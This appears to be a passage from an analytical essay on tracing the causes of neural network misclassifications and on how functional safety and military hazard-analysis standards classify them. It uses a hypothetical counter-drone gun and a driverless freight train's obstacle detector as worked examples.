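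Later methods measure the effect more directly. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained many networks on random portions of the training data, then fitted a formula that predicts a network's output on one test picture from the list of pictures it was trained on. This is reliable but takes a great deal of computation. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom report that, for large networks, the estimates of earlier methods that needed less computation often correlated only weakly with the true effect of removing data. Their method follows the influence of each example through the whole training process, and they describe its estimates as nearly optimal. The unreliability of earlier methods is therefore no longer a good reason to say that nobody can trace an output to its training data.

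Retraining once without the suspect pictures might produce the right label merely because the seed changed. Suppose the light aircraft is like the CIFAR-10 picture that only 36% of Jordan's networks labeled correctly. If removing the suspect pictures raised that share to 46%, the engineers would have to train about 380 networks with the pictures and 380 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they detected it, they could say that the pictures made the misclassification more likely. Holding the seed fixed would require training fewer networks, but the result would apply only to that seed.

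Even with a perfect attribution method, an engineer could find the cause of a misclassification without finding a fault. The training pictures that most influenced the network to label the light aircraft "drone" might be clear, correctly labeled photographs of drones against a dark sky. Removing them might correct this label, but nobody made a mistake by including them, and the network may need them to recognize drones at dusk.

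Attribution methods also cannot identify pictures missing from the training data, because they rank only the pictures in it. If the gun's team never photographed aircraft at dusk, no list of influential pictures will include any dusk pictures. Engineers can test for such a gap by adding the missing kind of picture, as Bennaceur and colleagues did with pictures of children and Tian and colleagues did with pictures of easily confused objects. Nobody had deliberately introduced the weaknesses in these studies, and changing the data reduced them.

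This is good evidence that data can cause misclassifications, but weaker evidence that the original data were faulty, because more pictures tend to help any network, even one whose engineers had collected a reasonable number. Humbatova and colleagues list "not enough training data" as a fault, with 14 instances, all from interviews. In practice, developers usually learn that they had too little data when the network performs worse than they hoped.

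A reviewer can do better with something to compare the data against, such as a requirement that the gun work at dusk. The reviewer can then notice a lack of dusk pictures before training begins.

### Suspicious neurons

Faults are hardest to find in the weights. None of the 92 types of fault in Humbatova and colleagues' taxonomy, which draws on developers' accounts, is a change to the weights after training. Researchers do introduce such changes when they test their tools, because this avoids retraining.

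Many tools for searching the weights use an idea from ordinary debugging. A programmer runs a set of tests and records which lines of code run in each. Lines that run often in failed tests and rarely in passing ones are suspicious. Hashemifar and colleagues apply this to neurons, which are active or inactive for each picture, much as a line of code runs or doesn't run in each test.

Their method first narrows the search to neurons that mattered to the decision. It starts from the final score and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this for every earlier layer. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 received 0.6 from one neighbor and 0.2 from another, the neighbors get relevances of 0.75 and 0.25. The method keeps the neurons with the most relevance and scores how suspicious each one is. One of its three scoring formulas, called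 Tarantula, is

suspiciousness = F / (F + P),

where F is the share of misclassified pictures for which the neuron was active, and P is the same share for correctly classified pictures. The method then links the most suspicious neurons of successive layers into a path.

In the gun's trial, the network mislabeled 80 aircraft and labeled 9,920 correctly. Suppose one neuron was active for 60 of the 80 (75%) and for 1,984 of the 9,920 (20%). Its suspiciousness is 0.75 / 0.95, or about 0.79, which is high. But the network correctly labeled 97% of the 2,044 pictures for which the neuron was active. A programmer can read a suspicious line of code and see whether it is wrong, but an engineer who looks at this neuron finds a few thousand weights and has nothing to compare them with.

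Hashemifar and colleagues tested the method on six small networks that read digits or classified CIFAR-10 pictures. They altered correctly classified pictures to make the suspicious neurons more active, then counted how many the network misclassified. For one network, accuracy fell to 31% on pictures altered to activate 50 suspicious neurons along a path. It fell only to 86% with DeepFault, an earlier method that ranks neurons individually.

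The experiment produced new misclassifications by altering the activity of certain neurons, rather than using planted faults or natural misclassifications. This shows that the neurons can affect the label. To show that they caused the existing misclassifications, the researchers would have had to change the neurons and check whether the wrong labels disappeared.

More recent work often relies on comparing the faulty network with one that behaves correctly. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) describes a search that ranks layers and then neurons by their contribution to a faulty output. The search requires, among other things, the faulty network and a clean version of it. This suits a network that an attacker has tampered with, if the owner kept a clean copy. The gun's engineers have no clean version, and if they had one, they would install it instead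 of repairing the faulty network.

Planted faults in weights differ from natural misclassifications in the same way. When a researcher replaces a trained weight with a random number, the correct value is the one the weight had before. The planted fault is like a damaged memory chip, which Turing would have counted as an error of functioning. In a natural misclassification, the weights are as training left them and have no earlier correct value. A tool can therefore find every planted fault and still give engineers little reason to trust it on the light aircraft.

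*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) examines natural misclassifications by ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained. ResNet-18 misclassified 163 pictures from a test set called RIVAL10. The researchers wanted to know whether the errors came from the encoder, which turns a picture into internal features, or from the head, the last layer, which turns the features into a label. As a reference they used CLIP, a network that links pictures with descriptions in words. CLIP labeled 145 of the 163 pictures correctly, and for these the researchers traced 61 of ResNet-18's errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. They checked the method by putting random weights in one part or the other.

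This can help an engineer decide what to fix. If the features are good but the head misclassifies them, better pictures may help less than a better last layer. But the method only narrows the error down to the encoder or the head, and in a ResNet-18 the encoder has about 11 million weights and a head for ten classes has about 5,000. The method also depends on CLIP having labeled the picture correctly, so a reviewer can use it to find where a known misclassification arose but could not have used it to learn in advance that anything was wrong.

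### Features that drive a wrong answer

Engineers can look for what the network is responding to, rather than for a bad neuron. Interpretability researchers study what the activity inside a network represents. Suppose the gun's engineers find a group of neurons that become active when the sky is dark. They can set those neurons' activity to zero, run the picture of the light aircraft again, and see whether the label changes to "aircraft". They can also paste the aircraft onto a bright sky and run the unmodified network on the new picture. If both changes correct the label, the engineers have good evidence that the network called the aircraft a drone partly because of the dark sky.

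Networks often rely on backgrounds. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated the objects in ImageNet pictures from their backgrounds and recombined them. When they chose backgrounds to mislead a network, it misclassified up to 87.5% of the pictures, even though it could classify the object itself correctly. Nobody had planted this weakness, and changing the background was enough to cause or remove the wrong label. More accurate networks tended to rely less on backgrounds.

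A reviewer can also criticize reliance on the background without having seen a particular misclassification, because the color of the sky does not make an object a drone. If the engineers discovered before delivery that a dark sky makes the network more likely to classify any object as a drone, they would already have reason to object. This is the best counterexample to the claim that a learned mistake has no recognizable defect behind it. The defect is a pattern in the network's behavior. It may involve thousands of weights, but an engineer can describe it in a sentence and test for it.

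The objection is not always decisive, though. If drones near the airfield do fly mostly at dusk, a dark sky is evidence that an object is a drone, and a network that ignored it would misclassify more objects overall. In D'Amour and colleagues' skin-lesion example, the surgeons' ink marks were also useful evidence, but only on marked lesions. A reviewer therefore has to know where people will use a network before judging which of its features are mistakes.

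Engineers also have to be sure that they found the right neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes five checks, designed for neurons that supposedly make language models produce false statements. One is to look for neurons outside the chosen group that behave almost identically to those in it. If more than about 30% of the chosen neurons have such a partner, with a correlation above 0.7, the choice may have been arbitrary. Another is to multiply the activity of the chosen neurons by 0, 1 or 2 and compare the effect with that of doing the same to random neurons from the same layers. Others test whether a slightly different analysis finds the same neurons.

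The engineers could easily add the comparison with random neurons to their investigation of the gun. Suppose that silencing 20 "dark sky" neurons corrects 30 of the 80 misclassified aircraft. If silencing 20 random neurons in the same layers corrects 28, almost any disturbance would have done the same, and the engineers have learned very little about the sky's role in the errors. If the random neurons correct only two, the engineers have found part of the cause. They would still have to check how many drones the altered network labels "aircraft".

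## Is a misclassification a systematic failure, a random failure or a third kind?

Whether or not the gun's engineers find out why the network labeled the light aircraft "drone", they have to protect other aircraft from the same mistake. In civilian industries, the measures they chose would depend on the type of failure they expected. Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with whether control and protection systems work correctly when people's safety depends on them. Its standards distinguish systematic failures, which come from design and production, from random failures, which come from hardware wearing out.

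### Worn parts and wrong designs

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable equipment, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unaltered reprint of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, includes the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure. Such a failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, operational procedures, documentation or other relevant factors.

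The line of code that reverses the gun's color channels would cause systematic failures. A new computer running the same program would mislabel the same orange aircraft, and the mistakes would stop only when a programmer corrected the line.

A random hardware failure, in IEC 61508, occurs at an unpredictable time because the hardware has degraded. Suppose the gun's motor controller breaks down once in 10,000 hours on average. Nobody knows when a particular controller will break, but engineers can measure the rate and install a second one. If the two break down independently, the chance that both do so in the same hour is

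(1/10,000) × (1/10,000) = 1/100,000,000.

A second copy of the program with the reversed channels gives no such protection, because both copies make the same mistake at the same time. Engineers therefore rely on disciplined development to prevent systematic failures. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and ISO 26262 has levels A to D. A higher level requires stricter design, coding and testing, much like the level of rigor in MIL-STD-882E. According to TR 5469, functional safety dealt mostly with random hardware failures until engineers began to use software for safety functions.

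### A fixed network repeats its mistakes

The gun network's misclassification fits the definition of a systematic failure well. With its weights frozen, the network mislabels the picture of the light aircraft every time. Nothing has worn out, and replacing the computer would not help. Preventing the failure requires a change to the network, the camera or the rules for firing. The definition counts changes to operational procedures as remedies, so it fits even if the misclassification results from the Bayes error, because the operators could still stop firing the gun at dusk.

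Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, give another reason to treat misclassifications like other software failures. They distinguish faults from failure modes, which are the ways a component can fail. Machine learning introduces distinctive faults, such as those in the training set or the arrangement of layers. But these faults can only increase the finished component's error rate, so that it gives an incorrect output for some input. Most conventional programs fail in the same way. Salay and colleagues conclude that failure analysis is no different for a learned component, and that the existing recommendations in ISO 26262 apply.

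An engineer can therefore draw the same diagram of how a wrong label leads the gun to fire, whether the label comes from a network or from a rule about wingspan. Salay and colleagues do not use the word "systematic" in this argument. But if one accepts their comparison, a misclassification counts as systematic, because ISO 26262 treats software faults as systematic.

Their conclusion covers the effects of a wrong label, and they are much less optimistic about preventing it. They write that engineers must assume a learned component will periodically fail. They also note that ISO 26262 assumes fully specified behavior, which a training set cannot provide. Of the standard's 75 software techniques, 34 apply to individual units of software. About 40% of those, such as the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, do not apply to learned components at all. Other techniques,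 such as code walkthroughs, need adapting. Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone could ever make the error rate low enough for the most dangerous functions. They recommend additional protection, such as several pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets.

The way engineers usually count systematic failures also poses a problem. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) assesses a camera system for driverless freight trains. It assumes that conventional software developed to SIL 4 has no dangerous design faults left, and so leaves them out of the calculation. It does not extend this assumption to the trained network. If the gun's engineers did, they would enter a failure probability of zero for a function that mislabeled 80 of 10,000 aircraft in its trial. The network's failures can therefore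 be systematic by definition and still be too frequent to leave out of the calculation.

### The same picture never comes back

The argument for "random" is that the exact picture of the light aircraft will practically never recur. Each picture consists of 30,000 numbers, and if each number can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 72,000 digits. Situations such as a light aircraft at dusk do recur, and the network mislabeled 45 of the 1,000 aircraft that flew past at dusk in the trial. An engineer who knows only the situation cannot predict the label, even though the picture determines it. A tossed coin also obeys deterministic laws, but people sensibly give it a probability of landing heads.

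TR 5469, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, similarly notes that many AI models are deterministic after training, but that engineers typically describe their performance statistically because the inputs are so numerous and varied. It treats this as an extension of the statistical assumptions that engineers already make about random hardware failures and about software with a long record of use.

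It is easy to turn the gun's errors into a rate. If ten aircraft pass each day and the network mislabels 0.8% of them, it will make

10 × 0.008 = 0.08

such mistakes a day, or one every 12.5 days on average. This does not make them random hardware failures under IEC 61508, since no hardware has degraded. A defender of the classification could reply that engineers care about wear only because it gives them a stable rate to work with.

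But the misclassification rate depends on the conditions in which the network is used. In the trial, one aircraft in ten flew past at dusk. At an airfield where half of them do, the same network would mislabel about 2.4% of aircraft, three times the rate in the trial. TR 5469 likewise treats such statistics as valid only if the test data are sufficiently similar to what the system encounters in use. Even then, according to TR 5469, engineers can obtain a confidence interval for the error rate but no hard upper limit.

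A second computer running the same network does not protect against a misclassification the way a spare protects against a worn part, because both computers will output "drone" if they receive the same picture. An error rate alone therefore does not justify redundancy. For redundancy to help, the engineers need detectors that make different mistakes.

### Six detectors on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues try to provide such detectors. Their train travels at up to 120 kilometers per hour on ordinary tracks with nobody aboard. The hazard is that the system reports "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. They consider a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour tolerable, or one in about 1,140 years of continuous operation.

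The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera and processor. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. The complete system has three of these modules and a second voter, which brakes the train unless all three modules report a clear track. Apart from faults in the voters and other hardware, which turn out to matter little, the train will therefore fail to brake for an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

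Published results suggest to Gleirscher and colleagues that no current detector of either type misses fewer than 2% of obstacles. They use 4% in their main example and assume that the train meets an obstacle, or receives badly degraded pictures, twice a day:

one module misses the obstacle: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

all three modules miss it: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

hazard rate: (2/24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

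The result is almost 300 times better than required. A single module would fall far short of the requirement. Gleirscher and colleagues put its hazard rate at about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but their inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than 1,000 times the limit.

The multiplication is valid only if the detectors miss obstacles independently. The next table shows the results under other assumptions, with each detector still missing 4% of obstacles overall.

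| Assumption | Share of obstacles that all six miss | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses are independent | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 290 times lower |
| A tenth of obstacles are hard to see: each detector misses 31% of these and 1% of the rest | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 74 times higher |
| All six detectors miss one particular obstacle in every 1,000 | About 10⁻³ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | About 830 times higher |

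In the second row, the detectors do not influence one another. They tend to miss the same obstacles because some obstacles are harder to see than others. To meet the limit, all six must miss no more than about one obstacle in 830,000.

There is good reason to doubt that they would. Lockfisch and colleagues found medical images that all 50 networks in a group misclassified, and Tian and colleagues found three networks of different designs that confused the same pairs of classes. Conventional software has the same problem. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people each independently write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Over a million test cases, the individual programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same case much more often than they would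 have if their failures had been independent.

Gleirscher and colleagues recognize the problem and propose a test. For every picture, a program identifies the pixels that each channel used for its answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the pixels used by the two channels are statistically associated. If they are, engineers retrain the network or change its structure. Fog and snow can spoil both cameras' images at once, but the researchers expect at least one channel to detect this and stop the train.

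They report no results from the test, and it seems poorly suited to its purpose. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the pixels they use ought to be related. Two detectors could also use different parts of the picture and both miss a gray cow against gray gravel. A more direct test would count the pictures that both channels misclassify. In 100,000 pictures of obstacles, independent channels would both miss about 160, whereas the channels in the table's second row would both miss about 970. Checking all six detectors this way would take more data, because engineers would need about 2.5 million representative pictures with no joint misses to be 95% confident that the system meets the limit.

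Gleirscher and colleagues also look for kinds of obstacle that the network has never learned to recognize. They divide the pictures it recognizes into classes and draw random pictures of obstacles until every class has appeared. They then calculate how many more they would need to draw for an overlooked kind of obstacle to appear with high probability. This could reveal a gap in training, but finding a rare gap takes many pictures. Engineers need about 3,000 pictures for a 95% chance of drawing at least one obstacle of a kind that makes up one in 1,000, and about 3 million if the kind makes up one in a million.

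This kind of redundancy would also have a greater drawback in a gun than in a train. The train brakes when its detectors disagree, and the calculation leaves out how often it would brake unnecessarily. If the gun fired only when six independent detectors all classified the target as a drone, and each missed 4% of drones, it would fail to fire at 22% of them.

### A limit and the condition that exposes it

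The third classification comes from the car industry. Salay and colleagues quote ISO 26262's definition of a hazard, which is a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item". Glare from a low sun may cause a car's camera to miss a pedestrian even though every part of the car is working as its designers intended. If nothing has malfunctioned, the definition does not cover the danger.

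ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Its two main concepts are the performance insufficiency, which is a limit on what the equipment can do, and the triggering condition, which is a circumstance in which that limit leads to dangerous behavior. The standard also covers insufficient specifications, such as a requirement that omits driving at dusk.

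This description fits the gun. The insufficiency is that the network cannot reliably tell small aircraft from drones when contrast is low, and dusk is a triggering condition. Engineers can use this description without finding a faulty weight or deciding whether anyone made a mistake. They search for conditions that make the network unreliable, then improve the network or restrict when the gun may fire. They also have to estimate the risk from conditions they have not discovered, because ISO 21448 requires developers to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios.

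One objection is that the new name describes an old type of failure. The same conditions produce the same misclassification, and only a change to the network's design or use removes it, so the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure still applies. In the dependability vocabulary, the insufficiency would be a development fault and dusk an external fault that triggers it. Salay and colleagues also did not treat wrong outputs as a new type of hazard. They wanted ISO 26262 to cover harm that occurs without a malfunction, but their example was a driver who stops paying attention because the car seems more capable than it is.

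These objections show that the categories overlap, but the new one is still useful. When engineers look for a systematic failure, they tend to ask what is wrong with the design. Looking for a triggering condition leads them to ask where the design stops being good enough, which is an easier question to answer for a network because they can answer it by testing, without understanding the weights.

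Engineers can also use the category too loosely, by calling any misclassification a performance insufficiency and the picture its triggering condition, which explains nothing. A useful triggering condition has to cover many pictures and raise the error rate noticeably. Dusk covers many pictures, and the network's error rate in the trial was more than eleven times as high at dusk as in daylight. But dusk does not explain the 35 of the trial's 80 misclassifications that happened in daylight.

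### Standards written for AI

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a specification for AI in road vehicles, includes all three types of cause, listed as output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the parts of a vehicle that use AI. Under this scheme, the gun's mistake at dusk would most naturally count as an output insufficiency, the reversed color channels as a systematic error, and a weight altered by a damaged memory chip as a random hardware error. All three could produce the same wrong label, so the label alone is not enough to tell which of them occurred.

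TR 5469, which covers functional safety and AI in general, keeps the two traditional types of failure and mentions ISO 21448 only in passing. It says that engineers need additional measures against systematic failures because developers of learned functions work more from data than from specifications. It therefore comes close to calling misclassifications systematic, though it recommends measuring them statistically.

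The Bureau of Indian Standards' reprint also contains an example of a scheme for deciding how far existing standards apply:

| Class | Can existing functional safety standards cover the technology? | Part of the gun's software that might belong here |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | The code that multiplies and adds |
| II | Partly, and engineers can identify extra methods to fill the gaps | The trained network, if adequate extra methods exist |
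| III | No, and no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently | The trained network, if they do not |

A single product can therefore contain parts from different classes. A separate scale describes how engineers use the technology. The gun's network would be at the top level, A1, because it belongs to a safety-relevant system and can lead to automated decisions. The drafters assign a car's camera network to level A1 and Class II, reasoning that engineers can still find ways to check properties such as robustness to small changes and behavior outside the training conditions. They also recommend giving redundant networks different training data, labeling rules, development teams and hardware, and looking for causes that could make them all fail together.

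Class II is hard to tell from Class III in practice, because engineers have to judge whether the extra methods are sufficient. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the European space standards organization, explains that ECSS's existing software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms but not learning systems, and the handbook excludes software in the most critical category.

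TR 5469 is a report and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a multi-part specification, TS 22440, to add them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, describes Part 1 as requirements that engineers will use together with the applicable functional safety standards, so the old division between systematic and random failures would presumably still apply. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 3, a collection of examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

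### If software does not fail

Leveson, the system safety researcher who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, rejects the question behind all three classifications because, in her view, software does not fail. It is pure design, with no physical parts that can break, and the computer carries out its instructions. Floridi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about copies of a program, but Leveson draws a different lesson from it, arguing in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents happen when nobody adequately controls how the parts of a system interact.

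One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Investigators think that its legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded during descent. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still above the ground. In Leveson's account, the legs and the software both met their requirements. The designers had not considered how the two would affect each other, so making either part more reliable at meeting its requirements would not have saved the spacecraft.

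On this view, the important question about the gun is why one wrong label was enough to make it fire at people. The designers could have required a transponder check, a second camera or a soldier's confirmation. The view is persuasive because any of these could prevent the shooting without changing the network's weights. The same argument applies equally to the Tornado that the Patriot shot down.

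The disagreement is partly about what "fail" means. In the dependability vocabulary, a network can fail without breaking, so Leveson's claim depends on a narrower meaning.

A more serious reply is that the designers of the controls still have to know how the network behaves. How strong the safeguards must be depends on how often the network is wrong, and whether they work at dusk depends on what else goes wrong then. An engineer who follows Leveson still has to measure the network's behavior, even without having to decide whether the network failed.

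### What each classification requires

| Classification | What the developer has to do | What the gun's engineers would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic failure | Follow a prescribed development process, look for causes, and change the design or operating procedures | The process covers data and training as well as code, and the risk calculation includes the mistakes that remain |
| Random failure | Measure a rate under realistic conditions and add redundancy to reduce it | The detectors rarely make the same mistake, and the combined rate is low enough |
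| Performance insufficiency | Search for triggering conditions, improve the function or restrict its use, and estimate the risk from undiscovered conditions | The gun handles dusk safely, and further dangerous conditions are rare |
| Inadequate control | Decide what the whole weapon must never do and design controls that prevent it | A wrong label cannot make the gun fire at a crewed aircraft unless other safeguards also give way |

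Most of these duties are compatible, and the gun's engineers could reasonably accept all of them. The duties conflict when a standard allows a measure against only one type of failure. Gleirscher and colleagues call the network's misclassifications systematic but use redundancy to reduce their probability. They explain that the European railway standard EN 50129 permits this use of redundancy only against random hardware faults. They conclude that the current European railway standards alone cannot support certification of their obstacle detector, so they turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows developers to include a trained network's remaining systematic failures in their calculations.

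## What should a hazard analysis record as the cause?

MIL-STD-882E requires engineers on a US military program to deal with the causes of a misclassification, but not to classify it as systematic or random. Suppose the analysts for the counter-drone gun open a record for the hazard that it fires on a friendly aircraft. The minimum contents of such a record include the hazard, the possible mishaps, the assessed risk, the measures chosen to reduce it and the evidence that they work, but not the cause. A later clause does require the program to document every software contribution to risk in the same tracking system. Appendix B, the non-binding guidance on software, includes an example log with a line for causes in the hardware, the software and the operator.

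### Grading a cause that may not be a defect

If the analysts follow Appendix B's advice to identify software errors by module and function, they will record labeling as the function and the network with its file of weights as the module. That entry shows where the wrong label came from, but not what is wrong there.

The appendix also gives example criteria for grading a software cause from High to Low. Most of them apply to "a software implementation or software design defect". The grade depends on how severe the mishap could be and how many independent interlocks or human actions could still prevent it. An interlock is a device that blocks an action unless some condition holds. If the analysts treated the gun's wrong label as a defect, they would grade it as follows.

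| What could still stop the shot | Grade |
|---|---|
| Nothing | High |
| A check for the aircraft's transponder | Serious |
| The transponder check and a soldier who must confirm the target | Medium |
| The transponder check, the soldier and a lock that the control tower can apply | Low |

The weights are the same in every row. The grade depends on the protection around the network, so the analysts can determine the grade without knowing what produced the label.

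The word "defect" causes trouble if analysts take it literally. Suppose they conclude that the light aircraft looks just like a drone to this camera, so the misclassification comes from the Bayes error and the software has no defect. Only two criteria can apply without a defect, and both lead to a grade of Low. One covers the degradation of a safety-critical function that does not already rank as High, Serious or Medium. The network gets worse at dusk, so these analysts could grade the gun Low even if nothing would stop the shot.

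The other criterion applies when the requirement is unsafe but the code is safe. A contract that lets the network label 1% of aircraft "drone" is an unsafe requirement. But the network mislabels 0.8% of aircraft, which is still unsafe, so it does not meet this criterion.

The drafters are very unlikely to have intended a Low grade for a gun that fires at one in every 125 light aircraft. Since the criteria are only examples, a program could replace "defect" with "behavior" and keep the rest. The existing text describes a defect as "occurring" during operations or tests, which suits an event such as a wrong label better than a flaw that was in the software all along.

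The binding part of the standard is less restrictive. A causal factor can consist of several mechanisms, so analysts can record the wrong label and the other things that led to the shot in a single entry. According to Appendix B, mishaps in software-intensive systems are likewise expected to come from combinations of hardware, software and human errors.

### When nobody can say what the analysis is

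The program has to complete the level-of-rigor tasks before the analysts can grade the software's contribution to risk. If any of these tasks are "unspecified or incomplete", the Department of Defense requires the analysts to record a default grade of High at criticality index 1, Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 and Low at index 4. The program manager must then decide and document whether to pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment so the appropriate official can accept the risk. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

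The gun has an index of 1 if it fires with no possibility of intervention, so its program must analyze the design and the code. The program can pay for the missing tasks only if someone knows what they are. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) lists questions that it attributes to the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA), the Navy's authority on weapon safety, which funded the research. One is what it means to analyze architecture, design or code when even the developer has limited understanding of how a neural network works. Others are how anyone can be confident that the software will meet its performance requirements, and whether the code used for training needs its own level of rigor. The paper gives the views of Navy engineers and is not Navy policy.

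The difficulty is clear from a test that Nagy and colleagues mention as part of code analysis at index 1, called modified condition/decision coverage. It requires engineers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the conventional rule about wingspan and speed, three tests are enough:

| Wingspan below 2 m? | Speed below 40 m/s? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Drone |
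| No | Yes | Aircraft |
| Yes | No | Aircraft |

The first two rows differ only in wingspan, and the first and last differ only in speed, so the tests show that both conditions matter. The network's code contains almost no decisions of this kind. It sets negative sums to zero and reports the label with the larger share. Two pictures that get different labels would normally exercise both decisions, so the engineers could test one drone and one aircraft and report full coverage without learning how the network labels aircraft at dusk.

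Nagy and colleagues conclude that a program probably can't perform all the required tasks on a learned function at index 1. If the gun's analysts agree, they have to record the function's contribution to risk as High. This default rating is the same for every network at that index, whether it mislabels eight aircraft in a million or 8,000. Flight tests can't change the rating, because testing is only one of the required tasks, but the results can go into the formal risk assessment.

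The standard's wording does not clearly prevent engineers from avoiding the High default by running a coverage tool on the network's code and declaring the code analysis complete. That would be worse than accepting the default, which at least brings the problem to an official who can refuse the risk.

The program could also write new tasks. The Department of Defense lets programs use other tables if they get approval, and Appendix B advises that the new tasks meet or exceed the original ones. Nagy and colleagues propose questions about each message or data source that feeds a learned function. They ask whether corrupted data would require more training examples, whether the developers could find or create enough of them, and whether those examples would represent the corruption accurately. The gun's engineers could answer such questions about a camera that sometimes sends smeared images.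 But there is no common scale for judging whether a review of training data meets or exceeds an analysis of code.

Nagy and colleagues mainly advise giving the network less control. When a mishap would be Catastrophic, they regard control category 3, which requires redundant independent safeguards, as the safest possible category for software that controls dangerous hardware or supplies safety-critical information. The gun's index in that category is 2, so the program would still have to analyze the design. If nobody can say what analyzing the design means for a network, the risk level defaults to Serious, and on their reading the gun cannot move to a lower category.

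They developed their advice on an invented system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages, each using a network to recognize the recipient's profile. Delivering a package to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap, so the case resembles the gun's. They found that functional hazard analysis could identify the dangerous functions without modification, but they added three columns to its worksheet. Analysts use these to record whether the function depends on approximate or incomplete data, whether conventional code could do the same job, and why a person or a conventional device can't check the result.

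### Three entries for the same shot

Suppose the gun shoots at a light aircraft that flew overhead when the sun was low. The analysts could record the cause in three ways:

| Causal entry | What the analysts can verify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "Network misclassifies" | How often it happens in a trial | What to change |
| "No training images of light aircraft seen from below" | Whether the images are missing, and how well the network labels such aircraft after developers add them | Whether the gap caused this wrong label, and what other gaps exist |
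| "Low sun, with no independent identification check before firing" | How often the network is wrong in low sun, and whether a new check stops the shot | How often an aircraft will get past the new check |

The entry "network misclassifies" is true and meets the standard's definition of a causal factor, because the wrong label triggers the hazard. It also covers every misclassification, whether the reason is poor data, an unlucky random seed or an ambiguous picture. But it does not lead to a measure that anyone can verify. The Department of Defense requires programs to verify that they have implemented each chosen measure and to validate its effectiveness through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. The only measure that follows directly from this entry is to stop the network from misclassifying aircraft, which no developer can promise.

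One defense of the entry "network misclassifies" is that safety engineers already accept "operator error" as a cause without looking for a defect in the operator. In *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, the slides for the same research, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) compare an AI system to a person doing a critical task. Both need the right training, and people should expect either to succeed only most of the time. The comparison is a sensible guide to how far to trust a network. But recording either "operator error" or "network misclassifies" as the cause can end an investigation too early, as "operator error" nearly did when the Navy first blamed the crew of the USS John McCain.

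The entry about missing training images comes closest to the specific software error that Appendix B recommends identifying, although the gun contains only the weights produced by training, not the images. An analyst can check that the training data contains no images of light aircraft seen from below. After the developers add some, the analyst can count them and test the new network on similar images kept out of training. If the network labels 300 of these without a mistake, the analyst can be 95% confident that it mislabels fewer than 1% of such images. For the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the network must label about 3,000 without a mistake.

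These checks show that the gap existed and that the new network handles such pictures well, but showing that the gap caused the wrong label would take repeated retraining with and without the images. The entry can also make the hazard look better understood than it is. Every training set lacks some kind of picture, such as aircraft with floats, towing banners or against snow. Investigators can pick the gap that matches the victim after a shooting, but analysts working beforehand need a reason to look for a particular gap, such as a requirement that the gun recognize aircraft directly overhead.

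In response to the entry about low sun and a missing check, the designers could add a transponder check, which analysts can test without waiting for the network to make a mistake. They feed the fire-control computer the label "drone" together with a friendly transponder reply and see whether the gun holds its fire. If it does in all 3,000 varied trials, they can be 95% confident that the check fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such cases. That result remains useful when developers retrain the network, because the check does not depend on the weights.

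An analyst who leaves the missing check out of the causes will still have to consider it when grading the risk, because Appendix B grades software causes by how many safeguards remain. Leaving it out is a fair reading of "mechanisms that trigger the hazard", since strictly speaking the wrong label triggered the shot and a check would have stopped it.

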